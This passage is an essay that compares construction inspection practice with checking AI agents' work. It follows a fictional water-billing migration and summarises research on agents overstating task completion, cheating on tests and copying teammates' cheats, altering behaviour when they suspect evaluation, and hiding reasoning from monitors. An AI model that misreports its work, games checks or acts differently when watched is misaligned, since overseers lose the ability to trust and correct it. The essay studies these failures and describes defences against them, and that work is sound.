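- **Change 1.** Saturday, 12:10, in answer to question 1.
- **New clause 31.** Charge one standing charge per property, however many meters it has.
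- **Still in force.** All other clauses, and all finished work that doesn't depend on the number of standing charges.
- **Check again.** Every property with more than one meter. Past bills for these properties include too many standing charges, so don't use their totals as correct answers.
- **Time.** Two extra hours.

The agent adds clause 31 to the specification before it changes any code. Without the instruction about past bills, the agent might later notice that its new bills no longer match the archive and restore the second charge.

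## Inspecting work in progress

By Saturday afternoon the water company's manager has answered one question and added one clause, but has only the agent's word that the code follows it. Clients and designers who stayed away from a site have long sent others to inspect the work. How much those people found depended on what they knew about building, whom they answered to, and whether they arrived before the next layer covered the work.

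### The king's viewers

A medieval English king often ordered work on a castle he would not see for months. He told the sheriff, the royal officer who collected the county's revenue, to pay for it out of the money the sheriff owed him. The sheriff then claimed the cost as a deduction when he settled his accounts at the Exchequer, the royal finance office. He could keep any money he claimed but had not spent, so he had a reason to exaggerate. The Exchequer therefore required the "view and testimony of law-worthy men", local men of good standing who had seen the work and vouched for the spending.

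This separated the sheriff, who spent the money, from the local landholders who confirmed the spending, but it was probably a weak check on quality. The landholders could see that a tower had gone up, but few of them could have judged the mortar inside its walls. They also lived in the sheriff's county, so they may have been reluctant to contradict him.

In 1256 Henry III decided that building works run by sheriffs had harmed him, and he appointed master craftsmen to oversee the works. *The relationship between the design, production and financial control functions* (1975), a study of English building from the University of Aston, places these craftsmen between the viewers and the later clerks of works. A royal clerk of works bought materials, paid wages and kept the accounts, while master craftsmen directed the building.

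Britain still has clerks of works, but their job is much smaller than it once was. Under the standard contract of the 1970s, the clerk of works acted "solely as inspector" for the client and took directions from the architect.

### From supervision to observation

American architects once had far more control over a site. The American Institute of Architects' standard conditions of 1915 gave them "general supervision and direction of the work" and the authority to stop it. *How have the architect's responsibilities changed?* (Wolfe, 2012) describes how they gave up both powers, beginning with a lawsuit over an explosion in Louisiana.

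The architects of a hospital there had specified a pressure relief valve for the boiler. A subcontractor fitted it to a water storage tank instead and tested the system without telling the architects it was ready to inspect. The boiler exploded and killed one of the subcontractor's workers. A trial court held the architects responsible because their contract made them supervisors and they had approved shop drawings that showed no valve. An appeal court agreed and raised the damages. The state's supreme court reversed the decision in 1961, holding that the architects had to check before final acceptance that the owner was getting the right building, but did not have to watch the work continuously.

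The Institute rewrote its conditions anyway. The 1963 edition required only periodic visits, and the 1966 edition made the contractor solely responsible for construction methods. In 1970 the Institute moved the power to stop the work from the architect to the owner. Courts had been treating that power as a sign that the architect was still in control and therefore had a duty to prevent injuries.

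The vocabulary changed too. According to the National Research Council's *Inspection and Other Strategies for Assuring Quality in Government Construction* (1991), by 1987 the Institute's documents used "supervision" to mean the contractor's management of the site. They described the architect as visiting to observe, and used "inspection" only for the two closer examinations at substantial completion and final completion.

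Paul Potts, in *Masonry Design* magazine, attributes the retreat to a wider change in the law. Until the 1960s, someone who had no contract with an architect could rarely sue for negligence, and few architects carried liability insurance. Courts gradually removed that protection. One of the Institute's 1992 agreements required the architect to "endeavor to guard the Owner against defects". Its 2009 replacement required the architect to report known departures from the contract and any defects observed. Potts argues that this wording protects architects from lawsuits more than it protects owners from bad work.

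An architect can meet a duty to report known defects by knowing about fewer of them, so inspecting the work closely became riskier for the architect, who was the person best able to understand what an inspection found.

### Work that the next trade covers up

Builders can do a lot between periodic inspections. In one case, the specification called for galvanized nails, but workers used ordinary ones between visits. Ordinary nails hold just as well at first but rust sooner in damp places. Once the nails are covered, an inspector can't tell which kind they are without taking the work apart.

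A hold point deals with this by stopping the job at a chosen stage until an inspector has released it. A contract might prohibit fixing the boards until the inspector has seen the nails. The builder must tell the inspector when the work is ready and then wait, so the check doesn't depend on the inspector visiting on the right day. If the Louisiana contract had put a hold point before the first firing of the boiler, the subcontractor would have had to call an inspector first. A milder version, the witness point, requires the builder to give notice but allows work to continue if the inspector doesn't come.

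Waiting costs money, so hold points suit stages where the next step will hide the work or make it hard to undo. At other stages, the designer can rely on the right to have covered work opened up. Under the American Institute of Architects' 2017 conditions, a contractor who covers work the architect had asked to see must uncover it and replace the covering at its own expense. If the architect had not asked, the owner pays when the work turns out to be correct, and the contractor pays when it doesn't. An architect with only a vague suspicion may therefore hesitate to use the right, because if the work is correct, the architect will have to explain the expense to the client.

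### Rules for an independent inspector

The nuclear industry has some of the most explicit rules on who may inspect. The US government adopted a quality code for nuclear plants in 1970, which appears in its regulations as Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50. Several of its 18 criteria concern independence:

- **Inspection.** The people who inspect an activity must be different from those who performed it.
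- **Design.** Someone other than the original designer must check a design, though both may work for the same organisation.
- **Authority.** Quality staff must have enough authority and freedom to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that someone has carried them out. They must report to a level of management that gives them enough independence from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety.
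- **Audit.** Auditors may not have direct responsibility for the area they audit.
- **Hold points.** If an inspection must take place before work can continue, the documents for the job must identify that stage.

The code allows a welder's colleague, rather than an outside firm, to inspect the weld, provided that the colleague didn't make it and doesn't report to a manager who will lose a bonus if the job runs late. When nobody can usefully inspect the finished item, the company must monitor the methods, equipment and people instead.

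Two inquiries, one from before the code and one from long after it, describe what happened when inspectors lacked authority or independence.

### An engineer in New York

The Quebec Bridge was to cross the St Lawrence River with the longest span in the world. Theodore Cooper, its consulting engineer, was one of the best-known bridge designers in North America, but he was in poor health and stayed in New York while the steelwork went up. Norman McLure, a much younger engineer, inspected the site for him and reported by letter.

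In August 1907 McLure reported that some of the steel members along the bottom of the bridge were bending. On 27 August he found one about two inches out of line, up from less than an inch about a week earlier. People at the site and at the Phoenix Bridge Company, which was building the bridge, disagreed about what this meant, and some thought the member had been bent before it was installed. The foreman decided to stop adding steel but then carried on.

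McLure took a train to New York and saw Cooper on the morning of 29 August. Cooper telegraphed the company's office in Pennsylvania: "Add no more load to bridge till after due consideration of facts." Nobody sent the order to Quebec. The bridge fell late that afternoon and killed 75 workers.

The royal commission that reported in 1908 blamed the design of the members that had bent. The engineers had also underestimated the bridge's weight and hadn't corrected the figure in time. Inspecting the workmanship would not have revealed either error. But the bends were visible while there was still time to clear the bridge, and the commission thought that better judgement by those in charge might have saved the men's lives.

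McLure took measurements, as an inspector should, but he had no power to stop the work, and Cooper, the only man whose opinion everybody would have accepted, was a day's journey away. A written rule to stop work if any member moved more than a stated amount would have made Cooper's judgement unnecessary for the first few hours.

### Nine tonnes of wall

Early on 29 January 2016, about nine tonnes of brickwork fell from an outside wall of Oxgangs Primary School in Edinburgh during a storm. No children had arrived. The school was only about ten years old, and engineers soon found similar faults in other schools built under the same contract. The city closed 17 schools that spring, affecting more than 7,000 pupils.

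The wall was a cavity wall, with an outer and an inner layer separated by a gap. Metal ties hold the layers together, and each end of a tie must sit at least 50 millimetres into the mortar. John Cole, the architect who led the independent inquiry, reported in February 2017 that many ties at Oxgangs did not reach far enough into the outer layer. At other schools, ties and reinforcement were missing.

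A bricklayer can see a wall tie for only a few minutes before the next bricks cover it. After that, a wall with bad ties looks the same as a wall with good ones, and it may stand for years because the ties matter most in a strong wind.

Several organisations could have noticed the defects. The schools were built under a public–private partnership, in which a private company arranged construction and maintenance and the council paid to use the buildings. The council largely relied on that company, which relied on the contractor, which relied on its bricklaying subcontractors. Cole found that the contractors' own quality checks had failed and that nobody had independently inspected enough of the work. He recommended that public clients pay for proper independent inspection, including by clerks of works.

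At Quebec the inspector saw the problem but couldn't act on it. In Edinburgh hardly anyone without a stake in finishing the wall inspected it at the right moment, and every later certificate was issued on the assumption that somebody had.

### When an agent reports that it has finished

An agent delivers its work to the designer with a report, usually a fluent one. *Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such reports can be trusted. Seven models each attempted 87 tasks that involved using tools and producing files. The models declared their work complete 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points more often than it passed the official tests.

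The three strongest models claimed to have completed every task they failed. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, passed 71.3% of the tasks and wrongly claimed to have completed the other 28.7%. Because it reported every task as complete, its reports gave no information about which ones it had passed.

Li and colleagues built a harness called SpecHarness that takes away the agent's authority to declare a task complete. It works like this:

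1. A language model breaks the instructions into separate requirements, each linked to the sentence it came from.
2. A requirement becomes binding only if it is mandatory and software can check it reliably. The others remain as advice.
3. The agent does the work. It may propose an action, a repair or the end of the task, but it can't edit the record of which requirements have passed.
4. A checking program examines the actual result, such as a file's location and contents. SpecHarness records a pass or a failure, with the versions of everything the program examined.
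5. If any of those things changes, the result lapses until the program has checked again.
6. The task can end only when every binding requirement has a current pass.

Averaged over the seven models, the share of tasks that passed rose from 61.1% to 73.1%, and the share wrongly accepted as complete fell from 32.8% to 12.8%. If SpecHarness accepted every task that passed, about one in seven of its accepted results was still wrong. It can accept wrong results because some requirements are too vague for software to check.

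The comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol show which parts matter:

| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The agent declares completion | 71.3% | 28.7% |
| VeriMAP, which checks the claim of completion | 79.3% | 20.7% |
| AgentSpec, which restricts actions during the work | 78.2% | 24.1% |
| SpecHarness | 85.1% | 6.9% |
| SpecHarness without its binding record | 81.6% | 25.3% |

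Removing the binding record hardly reduced the number of tasks passed, but it nearly quadrupled the number wrongly accepted. The checks help the agent do better work, but they protect the designer only if the agent can't overrule them. The full system also gives the agent feedback and chances to repair its mistakes, so the improvement in the pass rate doesn't come from the checks' authority alone.

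The fifth step is easy to overlook. In a separate trial, the researchers made 248 changes to things that earlier checks had relied on. With this step switched off, SpecHarness kept accepting the old results every time. Similarly, an inspector's approval of a wall is no longer reliable if somebody later cuts a hole in the wall for a pipe.

### Inspecting one stage at a time

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides a long task into rounds and inspects the work after each one. A manager agent, which can't touch the files itself, keeps a list of the remaining work and writes a small contract for the next piece. An executor has up to 30 minutes to carry out the contract, and starts without the history of earlier rounds. An auditor, which can inspect but not change anything, examines the result and reports to the manager. The auditor can use the executor's own account to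 decide where to look, but that account is not grounds for marking anything as finished.

On WeaveBench, a set of 114 computer tasks, the model Qwen 3.7-Plus completed 51.8% in an ordinary harness and 80.7% in this one. Its completion rate rose from 69.7% to 77.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which uses only typed commands, and from 2.8% to 8.3% on OSWorld 2.0, which consists of desktop jobs that take a person about an hour and a half. The OSWorld comparison is looser because the two versions operated the computer differently. On a subset of 34 OSWorld tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 12 with this harness, up from 7.

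The auditor's inspections used between 19% and 38% of the tokens. Overall, the new harness used 2.3 times as many tokens as the ordinary one on WeaveBench but 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench. A stronger model may offset the tokens used for inspection by making fewer mistakes. On the 17 game tasks in WeaveBench, average token use fell by a third with Opus and more than tripled with Qwen.

One case resembles the problem of the wall ties. An agent had to repair a faulty spreadsheet and provide pictures of the errors before and after the repair. In the ordinary harness, it started the repair before it had taken all the initial pictures, and then the original errors were gone. In the staged version, the missing pictures stayed on the manager's list as unfinished work, so the next executor took them first. The task score rose from 0.45 to 0.87.

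In these tests the same model usually played all three parts. The auditor doesn't see the executor's reasoning, so that reasoning can't mislead it, but both may misunderstand a requirement in the same way. This arrangement would probably satisfy the nuclear code's rule that inspectors be different from the people who did the work. A different model or an ordinary program makes a better inspector for something as important as customers' balances.

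### What the person in charge needs to see

Somebody still has to read the results, and 30 hours of an agent's work produces far more than anyone will read. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, argue that a user needs to know whether the agent's behaviour matches the requirements and which important decisions the agent made by itself. They also say each decision should come with a pointer to evidence the user can check.

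A passing test may reveal neither. The researchers planted 500 changes in 100 software projects, each of which altered what the program did without failing any existing test. One replaced an exact comparison of answers with a looser one, which would raise every score. They also collected 100 records of real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done, and cut each record off just before the objection. Eight models then acted as monitors and tried to find the decision the user was about to object to.

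Given the plain record, the monitors pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in only 34% to 55% of the sessions. For three of the models, the average fell from 67% in the shortest third of the records to 42% in the longest third. Sun and colleagues then used software to group the evidence by what the agent was trying to do, which raised the range across all eight models to 37%–61%.

The study also added this kind of review to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks. In one, a test of the connection to an outside service had passed by reusing an old saved reply, without contacting the service. A report of "connection test passed" would conceal this. Codex disclosed it with the review but not without it. Five tasks chosen by the review's inventors are weak evidence of how often it would help, and the study measured what monitors found, not whether people made better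 decisions afterwards.

### The announced inspection

Builders tidy up when they know the inspector is coming. Agents increasingly suspect that they are being tested, which makes it harder to predict from tests how they will behave on real work.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents AISI's findings on models it tested before release. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), says that in 96% of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The report also says that OpenAI's agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

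Awareness of a test does not always change a model's behavior. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's estimate that such awareness affected a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit records, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema criticizes Anthropic for saying little about whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much.

A small experiment suggests that they can get much better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut and sometimes added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, only went from 57% to 53%. The post calls these results very tentative because they came from a couple of days' work.

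In other tasks, peralice at first thought some cheating warnings were grading errors because Fable's explanations were convincing. But the code turned out to use different numbers from the ones Fable had reported.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Just telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Giving it an accurate description of what the evaluation was meant to measure improved its performance, while an inaccurate one lowered it.

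The two results may be compatible, because peralice's extra line revealed part of what the test measured. A bricklayer who hears that an inspector is coming on Tuesday learns less than one who hears that the inspector will check the ties. So a designer can tell an agent that there will be inspections, but has less reason to trust a trial whose purpose is obvious. If the agent behaves well in a Friday trial, that is weak evidence of how it will behave on Saturday night. The finished work is more reliable evidence, because a customer's balance is right or wrong regardless of what the agent suspected while calculating it.

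### A lock on the live accounts

So far the water company's agent has worked on copies. Near the end of its plan, it has to convert all 400,000 customer accounts to the new program's format and load them into the live system. New payments will then change the converted balances, and an error in a balance will soon be hard to separate from the effects of later transactions.

The manager therefore puts a hold point before this step. The manager also withholds the password to the live system, because an instruction to stop works only if the agent obeys it. To request a release, the agent must finish the conversion on the copy and submit its report. A separate checking program, which can read the copy but not change it, then collects the evidence. It also saves the old balances first, because nobody could reliably reconstruct them afterwards.

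The agent reaches the hold point at nine on Saturday evening. At midnight the manager reads:

| The agent's report | The evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts converted | Number of accounts before and after | 400,000 both times |
| All balances correct | Sum of all balances before and after | £19,200 higher after |
| All tests passed | Tests run again on the current version | All passed |
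| No decisions outstanding | List of choices that the instructions didn't cover | One: "Treat balances on closed accounts as money owed" |

The report is accurate about the tests, since none of the twelve example bills belongs to a closed account. But some customers moved away after paying too much, so the company owes them money, and the agent turned each of these credits into a debt. The sum of the balances and the list of choices reveal the error.

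If a customer's credit is *c*, the old balance is −*c* and the new one is +*c*, so the total rises by 2*c*. The difference of £19,200 therefore means £9,600 in credits. The checking program finds 250 closed accounts with an average credit of £38.40, which total exactly £9,600. This is strong evidence that the manager has found the full extent of this fault. The program also compares the balances one account at a time, in case other errors cancel each other out in the total.

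The manager refuses the release and adds a clause saying that credits on closed accounts remain credits. The agent corrects the conversion. The earlier test results no longer count because they came from the previous version, so the checking program reruns everything. At three in the morning, the totals agree and every individual balance matches.

The manager sees this at six on Sunday and still doesn't hand over the password. The evidence is good enough, but nobody who knows how to restore the old accounts will be at work until Monday.

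## Deciding how much to inspect

On Sunday morning every customer's balance in the converted copy is correct, but the manager doesn't yet know whether the new program will calculate the next bills correctly. The checking program can compare most new bills with past ones, but that doesn't help where the company has just changed a rule or the past bills were wrong. Somebody has to work out those amounts from the tariff. Working out 400,000 bills by hand at five minutes each would take more than 33,000 hours, so the manager has to check a few and judge the rest from them.

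### Sampling at the telephone company

In the 1920s, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed a method for deciding how much to inspect at Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone system. Telephone factories made parts in huge numbers, and inspecting every one often cost more than it was worth. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), they looked for the least inspection that would still protect the buyer.

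Their method, now called acceptance sampling, applies to a lot, which is a group of similar pieces from one source that a producer offers for acceptance together. The inspector takes a random sample of *n* pieces and counts the defective ones. If the count is no more than the acceptance number, *c*, the inspector accepts the lot. Otherwise someone inspects all the remaining pieces.

A sample may happen to contain a larger or smaller share of bad pieces than the lot it came from. The producer's risk is the chance that a good lot fails as a result, and the consumer's risk is the chance that a bad lot passes.

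Let *p* be the share of the lot that is defective. If the lot is much bigger than the sample, the chance of acceptance follows the binomial formula, which NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the US standards institute's handbook, gives as

P(accept) = Σ [n! / (d!(n − d)!)] p^d (1 − p)^(n − d), summed from d = 0 to d = c

Each term is the chance of finding exactly *d* defective pieces. With *n* = 50 and *c* = 1 there are only two terms:

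P(accept) = (1 − p)^50 + 50p(1 − p)^49

| Share defective | Chance of finding none | Chance of finding one | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.5% | 30.6% | 91% |
| 5% | 7.7% | 20.2% | 28% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 2.9% | 3% |

For a buyer who would accept a defect rate of 1% but not 5%, this plan has a producer's risk of 9% and a consumer's risk of 28%. Most buyers would find that consumer's risk too high. Dodge and Romig's published tables set it at 10%.

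The consumer's risk is the chance that a bad lot passes inspection, so the buyer can set it without knowing anything about the producer. This is convenient when the producer is an agent with no record at the company. But the buyer can't tell from this risk alone what share of accepted lots are bad, because that also depends on how many bad lots the producer submits.

Many combinations of *n* and *c* give the same consumer's risk. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) compares several for lots of 1,000 pieces from a producer whose normal defect rate is 0.45%. Each combination gives a 10% chance of accepting a lot that is 3% defective.

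| Sample size | Acceptance number | Chance that a normal lot fails | Average pieces inspected per lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 125 | 1 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 210 | 3 | 1.6% | 223 |
| 325 | 6 | Almost none | 325 |

The smallest sample leads to the most work, because the inspector must check the other 925 pieces if even one of the 75 is defective. The manager's calculation is different because nobody will check the other 399,950 bills by hand. If the sample fails, the program goes back to the agent.

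The arithmetic depends on the sample being random. The first 50 accounts in a file are not a random sample, because they probably belong to the oldest customers. The arithmetic also depends on the producer having made the whole lot under essentially the same conditions. Dodge and Romig also assume that the inspector never overlooks a defect. If the manager notices only four out of every five wrong bills, a lot that is 5% defective looks 4% defective, and its chance of acceptance rises from 28% to 40%.

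### Eight hundred community halls

One program calculates all the water company's bills, but different tariffs use different parts of it, so the bills aren't a uniform lot. Suppose the company has just changed the tariff for community halls, which applies to 800 accounts, and the new rule reads: "Halls pay half the standing charge and the cost of their water."

The company meant to halve only the standing charge, but the agent halves the whole bill. A hall with a standing charge of £18 and £42 of water should pay £51, but the new program charges £30. It makes the same mistake for all 800 halls.

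The halls are 0.2% of the accounts. The chance that a random sample of 50 includes at least one is

1 − 0.998^50 = 9.5%

To have a 95% chance of including a hall, the manager would need to check about 1,500 random bills, which would take 125 hours. But checking one bill from the halls' tariff would reveal the fault in five minutes, because the same lines of code calculate every bill on that tariff.

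Random sampling would be just as unlikely to find 800 unrelated mistakes scattered across the accounts. But those would need 800 separate corrections, and finding one would not lead to the others. Related faults are easier to find and repair if somebody looks in the right place.

A buyer of screws can tolerate one bad screw in a sample of 50, since it is little evidence that others are bad. But one wrong bill in a sample of 50 probably means that a rule is wrong for every similar account. The manager should therefore set *c*, the number of defects allowed in the sample, at zero and investigate any wrong bill.

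If a lot may contain parts of different quality, Dodge and Romig recommend sampling each part in proportion to its size. For the halls, that would mean a tenth of a bill out of 50, but the manager needs at least one bill from each tariff, however small.

Random checks are still worthwhile because targeted checks find only the faults that somebody thought to look for. But a clean random sample is less reassuring than people tend to expect. If 5.8% of all bills were wrong, a random sample of 50 would still contain no wrong ones one time in twenty, so a clean sample can't reasonably rule out 23,000 wrong bills.

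A workable rule for combining the two is:

1. Have software check every account wherever it can reliably determine the right answer, as it did with the balances.
2. Check by hand at least one bill for each tariff, each recent change of rule and each decision the agent made by itself, regardless of how many accounts it affects.
3. Use the remaining time on a random sample of all accounts, to look for faults nobody has listed.
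4. If any bill is wrong, find the cause, look for every account it affects, correct the program and draw a new random sample.

The manager has to check one bill for each of the 22 tariffs and 50 random bills. That makes 72 bills, or six hours' work. The bill for a hall comes from the second step.

### Deming's objection

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese manufacturers after the Second World War, thought companies relied far too much on inspection. Hunter's *Inspection is too late* quotes his argument that by the time anyone inspects a product, its quality, "good or bad, is already in the product". Deming supported this with a remark he credited to Dodge himself: "You can not inspect quality into a product." The third of his 14 points for managers, listed in the Institute for Manufacturing's *Deming's 14 points*, was to stop depending on inspection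 and build quality in from the start.

This is good advice for a company that runs its own factory, but a buyer often can't follow it. In the early 1980s Ford required its suppliers to show that their processes were stable and varied well within the tolerance. According to the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*, Ford could insist on this because it bought so much, while smaller firms usually can't and have to sample what arrives. Building clients are in a similar position, since the standard American contract described by the National Research Council leaves methods of work entirely to the contractor. In *The Inspection Paradox*, Poret (2020) complains that miserly project managers like to repeat Dodge's remark when they want fewer inspectors.

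Sampling can also improve the process indirectly. Under Dodge and Romig's plan, a producer whose quality falls has to pay for more inspection, which gives it a reason to fix the cause. An agent has no such reason, because the customer pays for its rework.

The billing manager has more influence than a small buyer but less than Ford. The manager can't retrain the model but can choose another one, rewrite the tariff rule, or have the harness test each part as the agent finishes it.

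Deming also worked out when inspection pays. Suppose checking one item costs *k*₁ and letting a bad one through costs *k*₂. If the process is stable, it pays to inspect everything when the proportion of bad items, *p*, is above *k*₁/*k*₂, and nothing when it is below. For example, if checking a bill by hand costs £2 and sorting out a wrong one costs £40, checking every bill pays only if more than 5% are wrong. If an AI reviewer can check a bill for a penny, the threshold falls to 0.025%, or 100 wrong bills in 400,000. That is a strong argument for having AI inspect everything, as long as it can recognise a wrong bill.

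### Whether agents that check more do better

An agent can follow Deming's advice to some extent by checking its own work as it goes. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 193 attempts at 45 tasks by three models in several harnesses. Another model sorted everything the agents produced into planning, acting, checking and other kinds of work.

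Checking made up at most 14% of the output, and most of it came near the end, when mistakes are harder to undo. Every attempt without checking failed. Among the third of attempts with the least checking, 36% succeeded, compared with 74% among the third with the most.

These figures don't show that checking caused the success. An agent stuck on a hard task may never produce anything to check. Shen and colleagues also pooled different models and harnesses, some of which were better than others for reasons besides checking.

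They then built a system that checks each part of a task against its stated goal before using the result. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the system completed 71.9% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 57.3% for the same model in a simple loop. On a set of hard software repairs, it beat the best single-agent harness by only two percentage points. The system also changed how agents divided the work and shared information, and no trial removed only the checking, so it is uncertain how much the checking contributed.

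### Cheating that spreads

Agents can produce related faults by copying each other, as well as by sharing a misreading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on problems from ImpossibleBench, whose faulty tests an agent can pass only by cheating.

Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' code, labelled as accepted or rejected. When the record contained a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

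Instructions sometimes led agents to cheat for the first time. Agents with an empty record cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and in 4 of 68 cases without that sentence. A manager could easily write the same sentence without expecting this effect.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the agents moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated.

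Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Models also behave very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the task.

When agents copy each other's cheating, an inspector learns less from checking many agents in the same team. Suppose 10% of agents cheat on average, and they work in teams of 100. If they cheat independently, checking 20 agents in one team will catch at least one cheat 88% of the time. If cheating spreads until each team is either all honest or all cheating, checking 20 agents in one team will find cheating only 10% of the time, the same as checking one. The inspector would do better to check one agent in each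 of 20 teams. After finding a cheat, the inspector should also recheck the work of every agent that could have seen the cheating.

The water company has only one agent, but that agent can see its own earlier work. When Vaid showed agents a cheat that had been accepted and presented it as their own previous attempt, 72 of 84 repeated it. An agent that cheats early in a 30-hour run may therefore cheat again.

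An honest agent's warning in the team chat reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 when the record had no labels. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who worked next also cheated. Removing rejected code from the record might help, though Vaid hasn't tested that.

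### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

That reviewer was looking for a plain violation of a stated rule. Judging whether a program does what somebody wanted is harder, because the reviewer may misunderstand the request in the same way as the agent that wrote the program. Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents can replace human code reviewers, acknowledges this risk when the same family of models writes and reviews the code. It recommends using several reviewers, possibly based on different models, and requiring them to agree.

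How much this helps depends on the share of faults that none of the reviewers can see. Let *s* be that share, and let *m* be the chance that one reviewer misses any other fault. If *k* reviewers otherwise work independently, the share of faults they all miss is

s + (1 − s)m^k

With *s* at 10% and *m* at 20%, one reviewer misses 28% of faults, three miss 10.7%, and ten still miss 10%. Adding reviewers reduces the second part of the sum almost to zero but leaves the first part, *s*, unchanged.

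Nobody has a reliable figure for *s*, but there is good evidence that it isn't zero. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. More recently, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* gave ten coding models the same 280 chains of requests. All ten failed on 16% of the chains at the first attempt. If their failures had been independent, all ten would have failed on fewer than one chain. This suggests that another model will often struggle where the first one did, but it doesn't prove that the models misread the requests in the same way, because some requests are harder than others.

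A different model can still find errors that the first model missed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents written by a Claude model. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest of the other models did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

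Extra reviews by the same model add less than reviews by different models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to estimate quantities. In most of its data, errors had a correlation of about 0.9 between two answers from the same model and about 0.6 between answers from two different models. Averaging ten answers reduces the typical error by only about 5% at a correlation of 0.9, compared with 20% at 0.6 and 68% if the errors were independent. These were small models making rough estimates, so the exact figures may not apply to code review.

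Extra review also has less to find if the writer has already checked the work thoroughly. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), GPT-5.5 benefited from a second look at its own draft but Claude Opus 4.7 did not, possibly because Claude had spent longer checking the first time.

The accuracy of single reviewers varies widely between studies. In the BOBA study, agents that had to say whether a finished piece of code was correct were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent accepted none of 157 faulty programs but wrongly rejected 26 of 143 correct ones, or 18%. Those programs were short exercises, while BOBA used real software projects, which probably explains much of the difference. False alarms also create work for people, since a reviewer that wrongly rejected 18% of 400,000 correct bills would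 leave them 72,000 to examine.

Reliable outside feedback helps more clearly. In the BOBA study, when an agent's work failed hidden tests, the researchers told the agent only that the work had failed and gave it one chance to fix it. The share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%, although the repairs also broke some things that had worked.

Disagreement between two reviewers is useful because at least one of them must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence because models that share a consistent error never contradict each other, so comparing their answers can't reveal it (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026).

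The rule for community halls could easily cause such an error. A second model might also halve the whole bill and confirm the wrong total of £30. The manager can reduce this risk by giving the reviewer evidence that the first agent didn't have. If the company's letter to the halls included a sample bill for £51, the reviewer could calculate the same bill with the new program and compare the totals without interpreting the rule.

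## Accepting the work and assigning responsibility

On Monday the billing manager has to decide whether to accept the new program. A building client spreads this decision over a year or more. The client pays in stages, takes over the building before anyone knows all its faults, and withholds some of the money until the builder has repaired them.

### How a building job ends

On a typical British job, an architect or surveyor values the work each month and certifies a payment. The client holds back a retention, usually 3 or 5% of each payment. With 5% retention on a £1 million contract, the contractor has received £950,000 by the time the building is ready.

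The contractor then carries out tests on completion, such as running the boilers, lifts and fire alarms while an inspector watches. The architect goes through the building, lists the remaining faults, and issues a certificate once the client can use the building for its purpose, even if it still has minor faults. Americans call this stage substantial completion, and the British call it practical completion. After the certificate, the contractor no longer owes damages for lateness, and the client takes over the building and releases half of the retention (£25,000 here) to the contractor.

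The certificate also starts the defects period, usually six or twelve months, in which the contractor must correct faults at its own expense. If it doesn't, the client can hire another firm and deduct the bill from the remaining £25,000. The original contractor can usually repair a leaking gutter for less than that deduction, so it has a reason to come back.

Retention is far too small to cover the client's loss if the contractor goes bankrupt halfway through, so many clients also require a surety bond, in which a third party (the surety), often an insurer, guarantees the contractor's promise up to a stated sum. In the discussion with colleagues, Spencer suggests that clients need such third parties because trust between two people isn't enough when so much money and so many years are at stake. If the contractor fails, the surety pays the client or arranges for another firm to finish, then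 tries to recover its loss from the contractor. It therefore examines a contractor's accounts and record before issuing a bond.

A careless certificate can harm the surety too. If an architect certifies more work than the contractor has done, less money remains to finish the job. *As the Walls Came Tumbling Down* (Block, 1984), a history of architects' liability, cites cases from the 1960s in which sureties sued architects over this.

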